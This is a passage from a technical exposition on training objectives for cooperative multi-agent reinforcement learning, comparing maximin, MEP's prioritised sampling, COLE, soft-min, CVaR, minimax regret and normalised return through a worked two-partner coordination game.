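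Gustafsson also proves that no rule can both ignore duplicates and satisfy four other plausible conditions. Of these four, maximin violates only strong dominance, which requires preferring one option to another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. An agent with the returns (9, 2) is plainly better than one with (5, 2), but maximin ranks them equally because both have a minimum of 2. A rule called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest returns, then the third-lowest, and so on, but it is sensitive to duplicates. It ranks (1, 2) and (2, 1) equally, but if the second partner is duplicated, it prefers (1, 2, 2) to (2, 1, 1).

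An agent trained with maximin may therefore fail to learn to do better with some partners, even when doing so would not lower its minimum return. In the ten-round game, matching E in only four rounds gives the same minimum of 40 as matching E in nine. Once all the prior's weight is on H, the agent gets no training in what to do after seeing E play A.

Villin and colleagues observed this in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Their agent trained with nine partners, including one who always defected. No agent can earn more than 3 points with that partner, 1 per round, and an agent that always defects earns at least 3 with every partner. The prior concentrated on this partner, so the agent learned mostly to defect and never learned how to respond to a partner who cooperates. They suggest that another policy could probably reach the same minimum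 and do better overall.

### How one partner can dictate the policy

The worst partner can determine the whole policy even when the agent can gain little with it. Suppose a match with H pays 0.1 instead of 4. Then 10x = 0.1(1 − x), which gives x ≈ 0.01, so the agent plays B 99% of the time and earns about 0.1 with each partner. The adversarial prior puts 99% of its weight on H, although the agent can earn at most 0.1 with H. Compared with this policy, always playing A would earn about 0.1 less with H and 9.9 more with E. Maximin ignores duplicates, so the agent would keep the same policy even if the population contained a thousand copies of E.

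Maximin also depends on how high each partner's returns are, not only on how much the agent can change them. If H adds its 100-point bonus to every game, E is always the worst partner, so the maximin agent moves from x = 2/7 to x = 1 and never matches H. The bonus made no difference to the average objective. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) lists immunity to such bonuses as an axiom and notes that Wald's maximin rule violates it.

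A cook who delivers many soups alone has the same effect as the bonus. The pair scores highly even if the agent gets in the way, so maximin treats this cook as an easy partner and puts no weight on helping it.

### A partner nobody can improve with

If the population also includes a third partner, Z, with whom the agent always earns 1 point, the minimum return is the smallest of 10x, 4(1 − x) and 1. It cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 whenever 10x ≥ 1 and 4(1 − x) ≥ 1, so every x from 0.1 to 0.75 is optimal. The returns with E and H are 1 and 3.6 at x = 0.1, and 7.5 and 1 at x = 0.75.

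Gradient descent-ascent also stalls. While x is inside this range, Z has the lowest return and keeps gaining weight. Once Z has all the weight, the slope of U is zero and x stops where it is. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which an adversary free to choose any environment picks one where all rewards are zero. They therefore train on regret, which removes the problem because every policy has zero regret with a partner like Z.

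Villin and colleagues keep raw return as an option by assuming that the population is non-degenerate (they write "non-degenerative"), meaning that for every partner, at least two policies have different expected returns. Z violates this assumption, as would any partner who can completely cancel out the agent's actions. Villin and colleagues consider the assumption realistic for cooperative tasks, as long as developers include only partners who behave reasonably.

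The condition rules out Z but not partners who are almost like Z. Suppose the return with Z is 1 if the agent plays B and 0.9 if it plays A. The population is now non-degenerate and the solution is unique, at x ≈ 0.10. If the return with Z is instead 1 for A and 0.9 for B, the solution is x ≈ 0.76. A difference of a tenth of a point with one partner therefore moves the solution from one end of the old range to the other. The agent's return with E is more than 6 points lower in the first case than in the second.

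Training can also stall with a partner even when a high return is possible. The earlier partner who gives 4 points only for ten right choices in a row is an example. An agent that makes each choice correctly with probability 0.1 earns almost nothing, and the slope of its expected return with respect to that probability is about 0.00000004. The partner meets the non-degeneracy condition, since a better policy would earn 4. But the maximin objective puts nearly all the weight on this partner because its return is so low, so the agent also stops improving with the others. The average objective would keep giving the other partners their normal share of practice.

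### Noisy estimates of the minimum

Developers cannot observe expected returns, so they estimate the return with each partner by averaging the scores from a limited number of episodes. The errors in these estimates tend to cancel out in an average over partners. The lowest estimate, however, is likely to come from a partner with whom the agent had bad luck, so on average the measured minimum is lower than the true one.

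The maximin agent in the two-partner game has a true return of 2.86 with both partners. Suppose a developer estimates each return from a single game. The lower score is 4 if the agent matches both partners, which happens with probability 2/7 × 5/7 = 10/49, and 0 otherwise. The measured minimum therefore averages 0.82, less than a third of the true value. This average rises to about 2.66 with 100 games per partner and about 2.84 with 10,000.

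Larger populations make the bias worse. If the true returns are all equal and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest estimate is on average 1.5 standard errors too low with 10 partners and 2.5 too low with 100. So an agent can appear less robust because researchers tested it with more partners, or for fewer episodes with each.

Gradient descent-ascent partly avoids this problem during training because it adjusts the weights a little at a time instead of picking out the lowest estimate. Lucky and unlucky scores mostly cancel over many steps, except when the projection cuts a weight off at zero. For a final test, a developer can use one set of episodes to find the worst partner and a fresh set to measure the return with that partner. This measurement has no downward bias, but it may be too high because the developer may have picked the wrong partner from the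 first set.

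## Smoothed versions of the minimum

The maximin objective gives all its weight to the partners with the lowest return, so a single partner can determine the policy or halt training. A smoothed minimum still favours partners with low returns but gives some weight to the others. Developers usually implement it through prioritised sampling, in which the agent trains more often with partners it currently does badly with. The main example is MEP, the method of Zhao and colleagues, which has two sampling rules. In the two-partner game, the rule they use to explain the idea leads to the returns (5, 2), between the average and maximin solutions. The rule they use in training leads to either the average or the maximin solution, depending on a single setting.

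### MEP's two sampling rules

MEP first trains partners that earn a bonus for acting differently from one another, then trains one agent with them. In the idealised rule, the probability of drawing a partner is inversely proportional to the agent's current return with it:

p_i = (1/J_i) / (1/J₁ + 1/J₂ + … + 1/J_n).

If one partner's return is half another's, that partner plays twice as often. An agent that tosses a coin in the two-partner game gets returns of (5, 2), so it would practise with H in five games out of seven.

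In practice, Zhao and colleagues use only the order of the returns, which they say is more stable. The partner with the highest return gets rank 1 and the partner with the lowest gets rank n. (Their formula leaves this direction implicit, but *PopGen*, which borrows the rule, spells it out.) The probability is then

p_i = rank_i^β / (1^β + 2^β + … + n^β),

where β sets the strength of the prioritisation. At β = 0 sampling is uniform, and as β grows the hardest partner takes almost every episode.

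Zhao and colleagues set β to 3. Their 15 partners are the beginner, middle and best checkpoints of each of five agents. The cubes of the numbers from 1 to 15 add up to 14,400, so the hardest partner gets 15³/14,400, or 23.4%, of the episodes.

| Partners | Share of practice with β = 3 | Share with uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest partner | 23.4% | 6.7% |
| Hardest three | 57.8% | 20.0% |
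| Easiest seven together | 5.4% | 46.7% |
| Easiest partner | 0.007% | 6.7% |

A standard measure of this concentration is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. It is 15 for uniform sampling and 6.8 here, so the agent's practice is about as concentrated as it would be with seven equally weighted partners.

The easiest partners may hardly play at all. Zhao and colleagues list 40,000 steps per pairing and 11 million steps per agent. If these figures also apply to the agent trained in the second stage, it trains in 275 pairings, and a partner that stayed easiest throughout would have about a 2% chance of being chosen even once. The agent could get worse with that partner, and the sampling would not adjust because the partner's recorded return would be out of date.

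The rule also does not distinguish unskilled partners from those with unfamiliar conventions. Suppose the five beginner checkpoints have the lowest returns and the five best checkpoints the highest, as seems likely for at least part of training. The beginners then get 79% of the practice, the middle versions 19.4% and the best versions 1.6%. Strouse and colleagues showed that it is a mistake to train only with finished networks, but it may also be a mistake to train with them this rarely.

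### Prioritised replay and prioritised self-play

The rank rule comes from experience replay, in which a learning algorithm stores individual steps of past episodes and trains on them again later. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) proposes replaying steps with larger temporal-difference errors more often. This error is the gap between the return the network predicted and a better estimate that accounts for what happened next.

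*Double Prioritized State Recycled Experience Replay* (2020) describes the rank-based version, which gives the step with the largest error rank 1 and replays each step with probability proportional to (1/rank)^α. With 15 items and α = 1, the top item gets 30% of the probability and the bottom seven together get 18%. MEP's rule with β = 3 gives less to the top item and much less to the bottom seven.

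More importantly, the two methods rank different things. *Prioritized Experience Replay* states that a step's priority would ideally be the amount the agent can learn from it, and uses the prediction error as a proxy for that amount. A low return is a worse proxy. If an agent always earns 1 point with partner Z, it will predict that return perfectly after enough games. The prediction error is then zero, but Z may still have the lowest return in the population.

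Replay methods also correct for their uneven sampling by multiplying the update from each step by a weight. At full strength this weight is 1/(N × P), where N is the number of stored steps and P is the probability of replaying this one. A step that is replayed five times as often then counts a fifth as much each time, so the average update is the same as with uniform sampling. MEP has no such correction, and adding one at full strength would turn its objective back into the average return. *PopGen* defines the agent's goal as the average return over uniformly drawn partners but then samples by rank without describing a correction, so its agents are trained on a different objective from the one it defines.

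Zhao and colleagues took the idea of favouring difficult partners from AlphaStar, a program for the competitive strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Its main agents trained partly by prioritised fictitious self-play, which selects each opponent with probability proportional to how often it beats the agent. The agent therefore meets an opponent that wins 80% of their games four times as often as one that wins 20%, and never meets one that always loses.

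Prioritised sampling tends to select skilled opponents in competitive games such as StarCraft, because an opponent that keeps winning is usually good at the game or at least exploits a weakness the agent should fix. In cooperative games such as Overcooked, it can select incompetent partners, because the partner with the lowest return may be the one that plays worst.

### Sampling by 1/J maximises the product of returns

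Zhao and colleagues describe prioritised sampling as a smooth approximation of maximin, but they do not derive the objective it follows. For the idealised rule, the derivation is short. The average update is

p₁∇J₁ + p₂∇J₂ + … + p_n∇J_n,

with each p_i proportional to 1/J_i. By the chain rule, ∇J_i / J_i is the gradient of log J_i. The update therefore points in the same direction as the gradient of

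log J₁ + log J₂ + … + log J_n = log(J₁ × J₂ × … × J_n).

Normalising the weights 1/J_i to sum to 1 changes only the length of the step. Sampling partners with probability proportional to 1/J_i therefore maximises the product of the returns rather than the lowest return.

In the two-partner game, the product of the returns is 10x × 4(1 − x) = 40x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1/2. The returns are then (5, 2), and their average is 3.5. The agent's worst return is 70% of the highest possible, and it gives up 1.5 points of average return, compared with 2.14 for the maximin agent.

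MEP's training fixes the sampling probabilities, takes a step to improve the returns, and then recalculates the probabilities. No step accounts for the effect of the policy on future sampling, so x settles at 1/2. Maximising the agent's expected return while letting the probabilities change with the policy would give a different answer. That expected return is n / (1/J₁ + … + 1/J_n), the harmonic mean of the returns, which is highest at x = 0.39.

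Unlike maximizing the minimum, maximizing the product prevents a partner with low payoffs from dominating the policy. If a match with H were worth 0.1 points instead of 4, the product would be x(1 − x) and the solution would still be x = 1/2, whereas the maximin agent would play B 99% of the time. The product solution still gives up 5 points with E to earn 0.05 with H, which is a poor exchange by most standards.

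However, the solution that maximizes the product depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If every game gave c extra points with either partner, the solution would move to x = 0.5 + 0.075c. With 7 extra points, the agent would always play A, as it does under the average objective. Adding the same amount to every return changes neither the average solution nor the maximin solution.

The rule fails when a return is zero or negative, because a zero return gives a partner infinite priority and a negative return gives it a negative probability. Zero returns are common in Overcooked early in training. A developer could not apply the rule to the earlier self-play agent, whose returns were (5.55, 0, 0, 0). Adding a small constant before taking reciprocals would fix this, but the shares of practice would then depend heavily on the constant. The first partner would get 0.6% of the practice with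 a constant of 0.1 soups and 4.8% with a constant of 1 soup.

The product is one member of a larger family. If the probability of drawing partner i is proportional to J_i^(−α), the same derivation shows that training follows the gradient of

(J₁^(1−α) + J₂^(1−α) + … + J_n^(1−α)) / (1 − α),

with logarithms replacing the powers when α = 1. Network engineers use this family, called alpha-fairness, to divide capacity between users. At α = 0 it gives the average objective. In the two-partner game, training settles at

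x = 1 / (1 + 2.5^((α−1)/α)),

which is 0.39 for α = 2, with returns of (3.87, 2.45). As α grows, x falls towards the maximin solution of 2/7, but it only gets there in the limit. At α = 10 the worst return is 2.78, compared with 2.86 for maximin.

### Rank weights and the jump in the two-partner game

MEP's rank rule follows a different objective. As long as no two partners swap places, the ranks are constant and so are the probabilities. Training then follows the gradient of

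w₁J₍₁₎ + w₂J₍₂₎ + … + w_nJ₍ₙ₎,

where J₍₁₎ is the lowest return, J₍₂₎ the second-lowest and so on, and the weights w₁, w₂, … fall from the hardest partner to the easiest. Decision theorists call such a formula an ordered weighted average. Economists use versions with falling weights, called generalised Gini welfare functions, to compare income distributions.

The formula is closely related to the maximin game against an adversarial prior, in which the adversary can choose any distribution over partners. Here the adversary has a fixed set of weights and can only decide which partner gets which one. It minimizes the total by putting larger weights on lower returns, which is what sorting by rank does. The hardest partner in MEP's population never gets more than 23.4% of the weight, however badly the agent does with it.

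With two partners, the weights are 2^β for the hard one and 1 for the easy one, before normalising. When x is above 2/7, H has the lower return, and the slope is proportional to

10 × 1 − 4 × 2^β.

This is positive if 2^β is below 2.5, or equivalently if β is below log₂ 2.5, about 1.32. The agent then moves to x = 1 and earns nothing with H. If β is above 1.32, x falls until it reaches 2/7. Below 2/7, E has the lower return and x rises for any positive β. The solution therefore jumps from (10, 0) to (2.86, 2.86) as β passes 1.32.

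*PopGen* uses β = 1, which is too weak to change the solution of this game, while MEP's β = 3 is strong enough. In *PopGen*'s usual population of four partners, the shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. These results do not carry over directly to Overcooked. The solution jumps in the two-partner game because both returns are straight lines in x. Where returns curve, intermediate solutions are possible.

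The effect of a given β also depends on the population. At β = 3, the hardest partner gets 89% of the weight with two partners, 64% with four, 23% with 15 and only 4% with 100. A developer who enlarges the population without raising β moves the objective away from maximin.

Duplicate partners can also change the solution, which they cannot do under maximin. With β = 3 and two copies of E alongside one H, the solution is still x = 2/7. With a third copy of E, the copies together hold 36% of the weight when H is hardest, which is enough to push x to 1.

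Using ranks avoids the trouble with zero and negative returns, and multiplying every return by 20 has no effect. However, ranks don't reflect the size of the differences between returns. With two partners and β = 3, the harder partner gets an 89% share whether the returns are 100 and 101 or 1 and 101. The idealised rule would give it 50.2% in the first case and 99% in the second. When two returns are close, noise in their estimates can also affect which partner gets the larger share.

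### What Lemma 3 proves

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues offer a proof (Lemma 3) that prioritised sampling improves the agent's lowest return. They assume that each return changes smoothly with the network's weights and that training uses a small constant step size. They conclude that if training converges, it converges to a local maximum of the lowest return, meaning a policy where no small change can raise that return.

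The proof covers an algorithm that always draws the hardest partner. MEP's rank rule approaches this algorithm as β goes to infinity, but at β = 3 with 15 partners, it draws a different partner 77% of the time. The proof's conclusion can be false for the sampling rules themselves. In the two-partner game, the idealised rule settles at x = 1/2, where the lowest return is 2 and any small decrease in x would raise it. The rank rule with β = 1 settles at x = 1, where the lowest return is zero and any decrease in x would raise it.

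The assumption that training converges can also fail. If the agent always practises with the hardest partner in the two-partner game, it moves down when x is above 2/7 and up when x is below. With a constant step size of 0.01, each move down is 0.04 and each move up is 0.10, so x keeps moving between about 0.25 and 0.39. The returns never converge, so the lemma does not apply, even though the agent stays near the right answer. This happens wherever the solution is a compromise between partners who pull in opposite directions, which is the situation maximin is for. Shrinking the steps over time would solve the problem in this game.

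After the lemma, Zhao and colleagues conclude that its solution has a lowest return at least as high as that of the policy that maximises the average return. The lemma guarantees only a local maximum, though, and their conclusion would follow if it guaranteed a global one. Suppose a game has two separate good ways of playing, with returns (3, 3) and (8, 6), and every policy between them is worse. Training with the hardest partner could stop at (3, 3). The policy with the highest average has returns (8, 6), so its lowest return is twice as high.

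Prioritised sampling may still work in practice, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments. For example, Zhao and colleagues got lower scores when they removed it from MEP.

### Soft-min and the mean of the worst partners

Two other smoothed minimums are common in optimisation. The soft-min replaces the lowest return with

−τ log[(e^(−J₁/τ) + e^(−J₂/τ) + … + e^(−J_n/τ)) / n],

where τ, the temperature, controls the smoothing. A very high temperature gives the average and one close to zero gives the minimum. Differentiating the formula shows that partner i has a weight proportional to e^(−J_i/τ), so a developer could implement the soft-min by drawing partners with these probabilities.

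In the two-partner game, the weighted slopes balance at

x = (4 + τ log 2.5) / 14,

using the natural logarithm. The solution moves smoothly from 2/7 at τ = 0 to 1 at about τ = 10.9 and stays there for higher temperatures. Negative returns cause no difficulty, and adding the same amount to every return changes nothing.

However, the temperature has to suit the reward scale. Suppose an agent serves five soups with one partner and six with another. If a soup counts as 1 point and τ = 1, the harder partner gets 2.7 times the weight of the other. If a soup counts as 20 points, the returns are 100 and 120, and the harder partner gets about 485 million times the weight, which makes the objective practically maximin. The same can happen within one training run, because the gap between partners can grow from a fraction of a soup to several soups as the agent improves.

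The other option is to average over the worst partners only. In finance, the mean result over the worst cases is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. There the cases are usually possible market outcomes, and here they are partners. For a fraction q of the population, the objective is

(J₍₁₎ + J₍₂₎ + … + J₍ₘ₎) / m, with m = qn.

The worst 20% of MEP's population would be three partners, each with a third of the weight. This is an ordered weighted average with equal weights for the worst m partners and zero for the rest. If qn is not a whole number, the last partner in the group gets partial weight. The two-partner game again has only two outcomes. The agent always plays A if q is above 0.7 and plays the maximin solution if q is below 0.7.

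CVaR is easier to interpret than β or τ, since "the worst fifth of partners" means the same in a large population as in a small one. But the agent trains only with partners in that group, so it can forget how to play with another partner until its return with that partner falls far enough to bring them back in. The developer must keep testing all partners to notice this.

The table compares how the four rules behave in general.

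| Rule | Weight on partner i | Closer to maximin when | Zero or negative returns | Every return multiplied by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power rule | J_i^(−α) | α rises | Rule breaks down | No effect |
| Rank rule | rank_i^β | β rises | No problem | No effect |
| Soft-min | e^(−J_i/τ) | τ falls | No problem | Same as dividing τ by 20 |
| CVaR | Equal for the worst fraction q, otherwise zero | q falls | No problem | No effect |

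Their solutions to the two-partner game are as follows.

| Objective | x | Return with E | Return with H | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average; rank rule, β = 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Soft-min, τ = 5 | 0.61 | 6.13 | 1.55 | 3.84 |
| Power rule, α = 1 | 0.50 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Power rule, α = 2 | 0.39 | 3.87 | 2.45 | 3.16 |
| Soft-min, τ = 1 | 0.35 | 3.51 | 2.60 | 3.05 |
| Maximin; rank rule, β = 3; CVaR, q = 0.5 | 0.29 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

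Smoothing helps most with partners like Z, who stop maximin training because the agent's return with them never changes. Under the power rule and the soft-min, Z only adds a constant to the sum, so the solution is the same as without Z. The rank rule with β = 3 gives Z the largest weight, but the weight on the other partners is enough to bring x to 2/7. CVaR does the same if the group includes two of the three partners, but stalls like maximin if it includes only one.

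Z still takes up practice time. When the agent reaches its solution, it plays 59% of its games with Z under the idealised MEP rule, 75% under the rank rule and 78% under a soft-min with τ = 1, and it learns nothing from these games.

### COLE's weights come from the whole population

All these rules measure how well a partner does with the agent in training. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced COLE, which instead measures how well a partner does with the whole population. Li and colleagues had examined an MEP training run in Overcooked and found that the mean return kept rising, but after a while many strategies earned more with earlier strategies than with newer ones. They call this failure cooperative incompatibility.

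COLE has no separate partner population. It grows one pool of strategies, each of which serves as a partner for later ones:

1. Let every pair of strategies in the pool play, and record their average return.
2. Calculate a weight for each strategy, with higher weights for those that cooperate badly with the others.
3. Train a new strategy with partners drawn according to these weights, and also with itself.
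4. Add it to the pool and start again.

In step 2, COLE first scores each strategy's popularity with weighted PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by their links. It then values a group of strategies by the average return between its members, weighted by the inverse of these scores so that unpopular members count more. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings, measures how much each strategy adds to the group's value, averaged over all the orders in which the group could form. COLE reverses the result, so strategies that add little get high weights. A simpler version replaces the Shapley value with a weighted sum of each strategy's returns.

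The reversal makes the weights surprisingly even. If φ_i is a strategy's share of the total Shapley value, its weight is

(1 − φ_i) / (n − 1).

In a pool of ten, a strategy that adds nothing is sampled 11.1% of the time, compared with 10% under uniform sampling, and one that adds 30% of the value is sampled 7.8% of the time. Only a strategy with a negative Shapley value, which makes groups worse on average, could be sampled more than 11.1% of the time. COLE's weights are therefore much closer to uniform than MEP's. Li and colleagues also add a bonus for strategies that have played few games, so that training doesn't keep using the same few partners.

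Their test for incompatibility also differs from a worst-case test. It counts how many strategies earn their highest return with the new strategy, so being a good partner for everyone is not enough. In the two-partner game, E would do best with an agent that always plays A, and H with one that always plays B. If both of these agents were in the pool, neither E nor H would prefer the maximin agent, although its lowest return is higher than either specialist's.

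Weights based on the whole pool are less sensitive to a new strategy's temporary difficulties, but they can also fail to reflect its real ones. Suppose nine of ten strategies play well together and the tenth follows a different convention. The tenth will have a high weight even if the new strategy has already learned to work with it. If the new strategy fails with one of the nine, that partner's weight will stay low because the other eight play well with it.

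## Regret and normalised return as alternatives to raw return

A low return can mean that the agent plays badly with a partner, or that no agent could do much better. Maximin and MEP's sampling rules treat both cases alike because they use only the agent's return. Suppose an agent in the *PopGen* kitchen serves 0.70 soups per episode with the partner who never switches the pot on, and the best possible is 0.72. With another partner it serves 3 soups, and the best possible is 6. Maximin would keep the agent practising with the first partner, although it could gain at most 0.02 soups per episode there, compared with 3 with the second.

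Comparing the agent with the best response to each partner avoids this mistake. Regret is the difference between the two returns, and normalised return is their ratio:

R_i(π) = J_i* − J_i(π) and N_i(π) = J_i(π) / J_i*.

The agent in the kitchen has a regret of 0.02 soups with one partner and 3 with the other, and normalised returns of 97% and 50%. By both measures, the agent has more room to improve with the second partner, but optimising the two measures can lead to different policies. In the two-partner game, minimising the largest regret gives returns of 7.14 with the first partner and 1.14 with the second, while maximising the lowest normalised return gives 5 and 2.

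### Minimising the largest regret

The minimax regret objective is

min over π of max over i of R_i(π).

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, credit minimax regret to Leonard Savage's 1951 article *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, published a year after Wald's book. Much of the recent work on minimax regret comes from unsupervised environment design, which trains an agent in environments, such as mazes, that an adversary selects. The field's ideas can also apply to partners with fixed policies.

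In the two-partner game, the best responses earn 10 and 4, so the regrets are

R_E = 10 − 10x = 10(1 − x) and R_H = 4 − 4(1 − x) = 4x.

Raising x lowers the regret with E and raises the regret with H. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at x = 5/7, where both are 20/7, or about 2.86. The agent then earns 7.14 with E and 1.14 with H, for an average of 4.14.

This solution swaps the two action probabilities of the maximin solution, x = 2/7. If a match gives a return of a with E and b with H, the maximin agent plays A with probability b/(a + b) and the minimax regret agent with probability a/(a + b). Maximin favours matching H because that match gives the lower return, while minimax regret favours matching E because failing to match E forgoes more return.

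Villin and colleagues use the same gradient descent-ascent algorithm for both objectives and change only the update to the prior. Under the regret objective, the prior gains weight where regret is high, instead of losing weight where return is high. At x = 0.5 the regrets are (5, 2), so a step size of 0.02 shifts the prior from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.53, 0.47), towards E, whereas with raw return it shifted towards H. The policy step stays the same because J_i* is a constant, so the slope of the regret is the slope of the return with its sign reversed.

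For the same reason, both objectives have the same adversarial prior in this game, 2/7 on E and 5/7 on H, even though they lead to different policies.

The agent always earns 1 point with partner Z, so J_Z* = 1 and its regret with Z is zero under every policy. Z therefore never affects the solution, and its weight in the prior falls to zero. The same is true of partners almost like Z, with returns between 0.9 and 1. Their regret is at most 0.1, so x stays at 5/7, whereas the maximin solution jumped between about 0.10 and 0.76.

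Regret also fixes a problem with maximin in the ten-round game. A maximin agent could match E in only four rounds without lowering its minimum return of 40. Its regret with E would then be 60, so minimax regret training would give it more practice with E. The minimax regret solution is again to play A with probability 5/7 in the blind first round, then match the partner in every later round. This gives returns of (97.14, 37.14).

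### Averaging regret changes nothing

A developer who replaces average return with average regret gets the same agent as before. The average regret is

(J₁* + … + J_n*) / n − (J₁ + … + J_n) / n,

and the first term does not depend on the agent. Minimising the whole expression therefore means maximising the average return. Wang and colleagues make this point for any fixed distribution over partners. In the two-partner game the average regret is 7 − (2 + 3x) = 5 − 3x, which is lowest at x = 1, where the agent never matches H.

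Regret matters only when it affects how much weight each partner gets. Putting all the weight on the worst case is the extreme version, but a smoother weighting would also work. For example, MEP's rank rule with β = 3 would settle at x = 5/7 if it ranked partners by regret instead of return. *MAESTRO* (2023) similarly uses regret to choose both environments and co-players. When the environment is fixed, its method becomes a variant of AlphaStar's prioritised self-play that uses estimated regret instead of the probability of winning.

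Average and worst-case regret differ greatly when training stops slightly short of the optimum. Suppose an agent can recognise each of 100 partners and could score 10 points with every one. If it scores 0 with one partner and 10 with each of the others, its average regret is only 0.1, so training may well stop there, but its largest regret is 10, the highest possible.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves a result of this kind for environments. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is almost always in the top-left corner. A mouse that has learned only to go to the corner has a nearly perfect average return, so an average-return objective may accept it. An adversary that maximises regret would move the cheese. The paper proves that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret loses at most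 ε on average over any mix of environments, provided the policy can see which environment it is in. In the experiments, regret-based training made this kind of mistake less often than training on a fixed distribution, but did not eliminate it.

An agent that cannot recognise its partner gets a weaker guarantee, because some regret is unavoidable. In the two-partner game, a policy within ε of the minimax regret solution can still get a return 20/7 + ε lower than an agent that knows its partner.

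### Normalised return

Maximin on normalised return has the objective

max over π of min over i of J_i(π) / J_i*.

In the two-partner game the ratios are 10x/10 = x and 4(1 − x)/4 = 1 − x, so the solution is x = 1/2, where the agent earns half of the best possible return with each partner. Since J_i / J_i* equals 1 − R_i / J_i*, the objective is equivalent to minimising the largest ratio of regret to the best response's return.

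Unlike average regret, average normalised return is a different objective from average return, because the division gives partners different weights. A point earned with H counts 2.5 times as much as a point earned with E. In the two-partner game, this exactly cancels the advantage of matching E. The average is (x + 1 − x)/2 = 1/2 for every x, so an agent that never matches H scores as well as one that tosses a coin. Averaging normalised returns therefore does not prevent neglect. This also matters when researchers use normalised return as a test score, which they call BR-Prox.

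The two measures differ most when the agent has much more at stake with some partners than with others. If a match with H gave a return of 0.1 instead of 4, minimax regret would have the agent play A 99% of the time, so it would rarely match H. The normalised solution would stay at x = 1/2, as the solution that maximises the product of the returns did.

Regret and normalised return also respond differently to changes in the reward scale. If H adds 100 points to every game, whatever the agent does, J_H and J_H* both rise by 100 and the regret stays the same. But the normalised return with H is then at least 96%, so the maximin solution for normalised return rises to x = 0.96. If H instead multiplies every reward by 10, the normalised returns stay the same, but regret with H can now reach 40 points, so the minimax regret solution falls to x = 0.2.

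Unlike regret, normalised return also requires returns to have a meaningful zero. It is undefined for a partner with whom no agent can score, because J_i* is then zero, and it makes little sense if returns can be negative.

Both measures can favour a different policy when the agent gains an action that it never uses. Suppose it has a third action, C, which earns 12 with H and loses 100 with E. None of the three objectives leads to a policy that plays C, because the loss with E is too large. But an agent that knew it was playing with H would choose C, so J_H* rises from 4 to 12, and every policy that avoids C now seems to do badly with H. The minimax regret solution drops from x = 5/7 to x = 1/7, and the normalised solution drops from x = 1/2 to x = 1/4. Decision theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Maximin on raw return does not have this fault,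 because it does not use J_H*.

The table gives the probability of playing A that solves each version of the game.

| Version of the game | Maximin return | Minimax regret | Maximin normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| A match with H pays 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| H adds 100 points to every game | 1 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Z joins the population | Anything from 0.10 to 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
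| The agent can also play C | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

### When each objective is reasonable

Raw return is the right measure when the outcome must never fall below some threshold. Villin and colleagues recommend it for such cases and give minimising casualties in surgery as an example. A robot that does almost as well as possible with a poor surgeon has low regret, but the patient may still be harmed. If the agent in the two-partner game has to average at least 2.5 points with every partner, the maximin solution meets the requirement with 2.86. The other two solutions fail because they average only 1.14 and 2 with H.

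Minimax regret suits a developer who does not know the mix of partners and considers a lost point equally bad with any of them. The minimax regret agent earns 2.86 points per game less than an agent that always knows its partner, whatever the mix of E and H. The maximin agent can earn up to 7.14 points less, if every partner is like E, and the agent that maximises the average can earn up to 4 points less, if every partner is like H.

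The drawback of regret is that weak partners have little influence. Suppose a slow cook can serve at most 2 soups with any agent and a fast cook at most 10. One lost soup is half of what the slow pair could achieve and a tenth of what the fast pair could, but regret counts both losses equally. This is correct if the goal is to serve as many soups as possible, but it is a poor choice for an assistant meant to help beginners as much as experts.

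Normalised return fits that second purpose better, since it sets the same target for every partner, as a share of the possible return. It also helps when points are not comparable, such as when a developer combines results from different Overcooked layouts. But it can require large sacrifices for tiny gains, as it does when a match with H yields 0.1.

### The cost of best responses

Calculating either measure requires J_i* for every partner, which normally means training a separate agent for each one. In their cooking experiments, Villin and colleagues trained each best response for 10 million steps with PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm. For ten training partners, this comes to 100 million steps, while the agent itself trained for at most 40 million.

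Training a best response is also unlikely to find the exact optimum, and if it falls short, the developer underestimates the regret. Suppose the best response to H reaches 2 points instead of 4. The estimated regret with H is then 4x − 2, and setting it equal to 10(1 − x) gives x = 0.86 instead of 0.71. The agent's return with H falls from 1.14 to 0.57. If the training fails completely and the estimate of J_H* is zero, x rises to 1 and the agent's return with H falls to zero.

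Such failures are most likely with partners who are hard to learn from. With the partner who gives 4 points only after ten right choices in a row, a best response may never earn a reward. The estimated regret would then be zero, and the partner would drop out of training just as Z does, although the true regret is 4 points. Regret can therefore remove impossible partners from training only if the developer can distinguish them from difficult ones.

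Overestimates also harm training. If the developer believes an agent could earn 5 points with Z, the regret with Z appears to be 4 under every policy. This is more than the 2.86 at the true solution, so the prior moves to Z and training stalls. Villin and colleagues suspect that inexact best responses are one reason their regret-trained agents did worse overall than their maximin agents.

To save computation, they suggest either using approximate best responses or calculating them for only a sample of the partners. Other researchers avoid separate training runs altogether.

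*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses regret to search for new training partners, and replaces J_i* with the return that a partner earns with a copy of itself. This takes only a few extra episodes. The estimate is correct for E and H, because two copies of either partner always match. But a partner may earn less with a copy of itself than with its best response, and can never earn more, so the estimate can be too low. In the *PopGen* kitchen, two copies of a cook who never fetches an onion have nothing to cook, so their return is zero, even if the cook could serve many soups with an agent that filled the pot.

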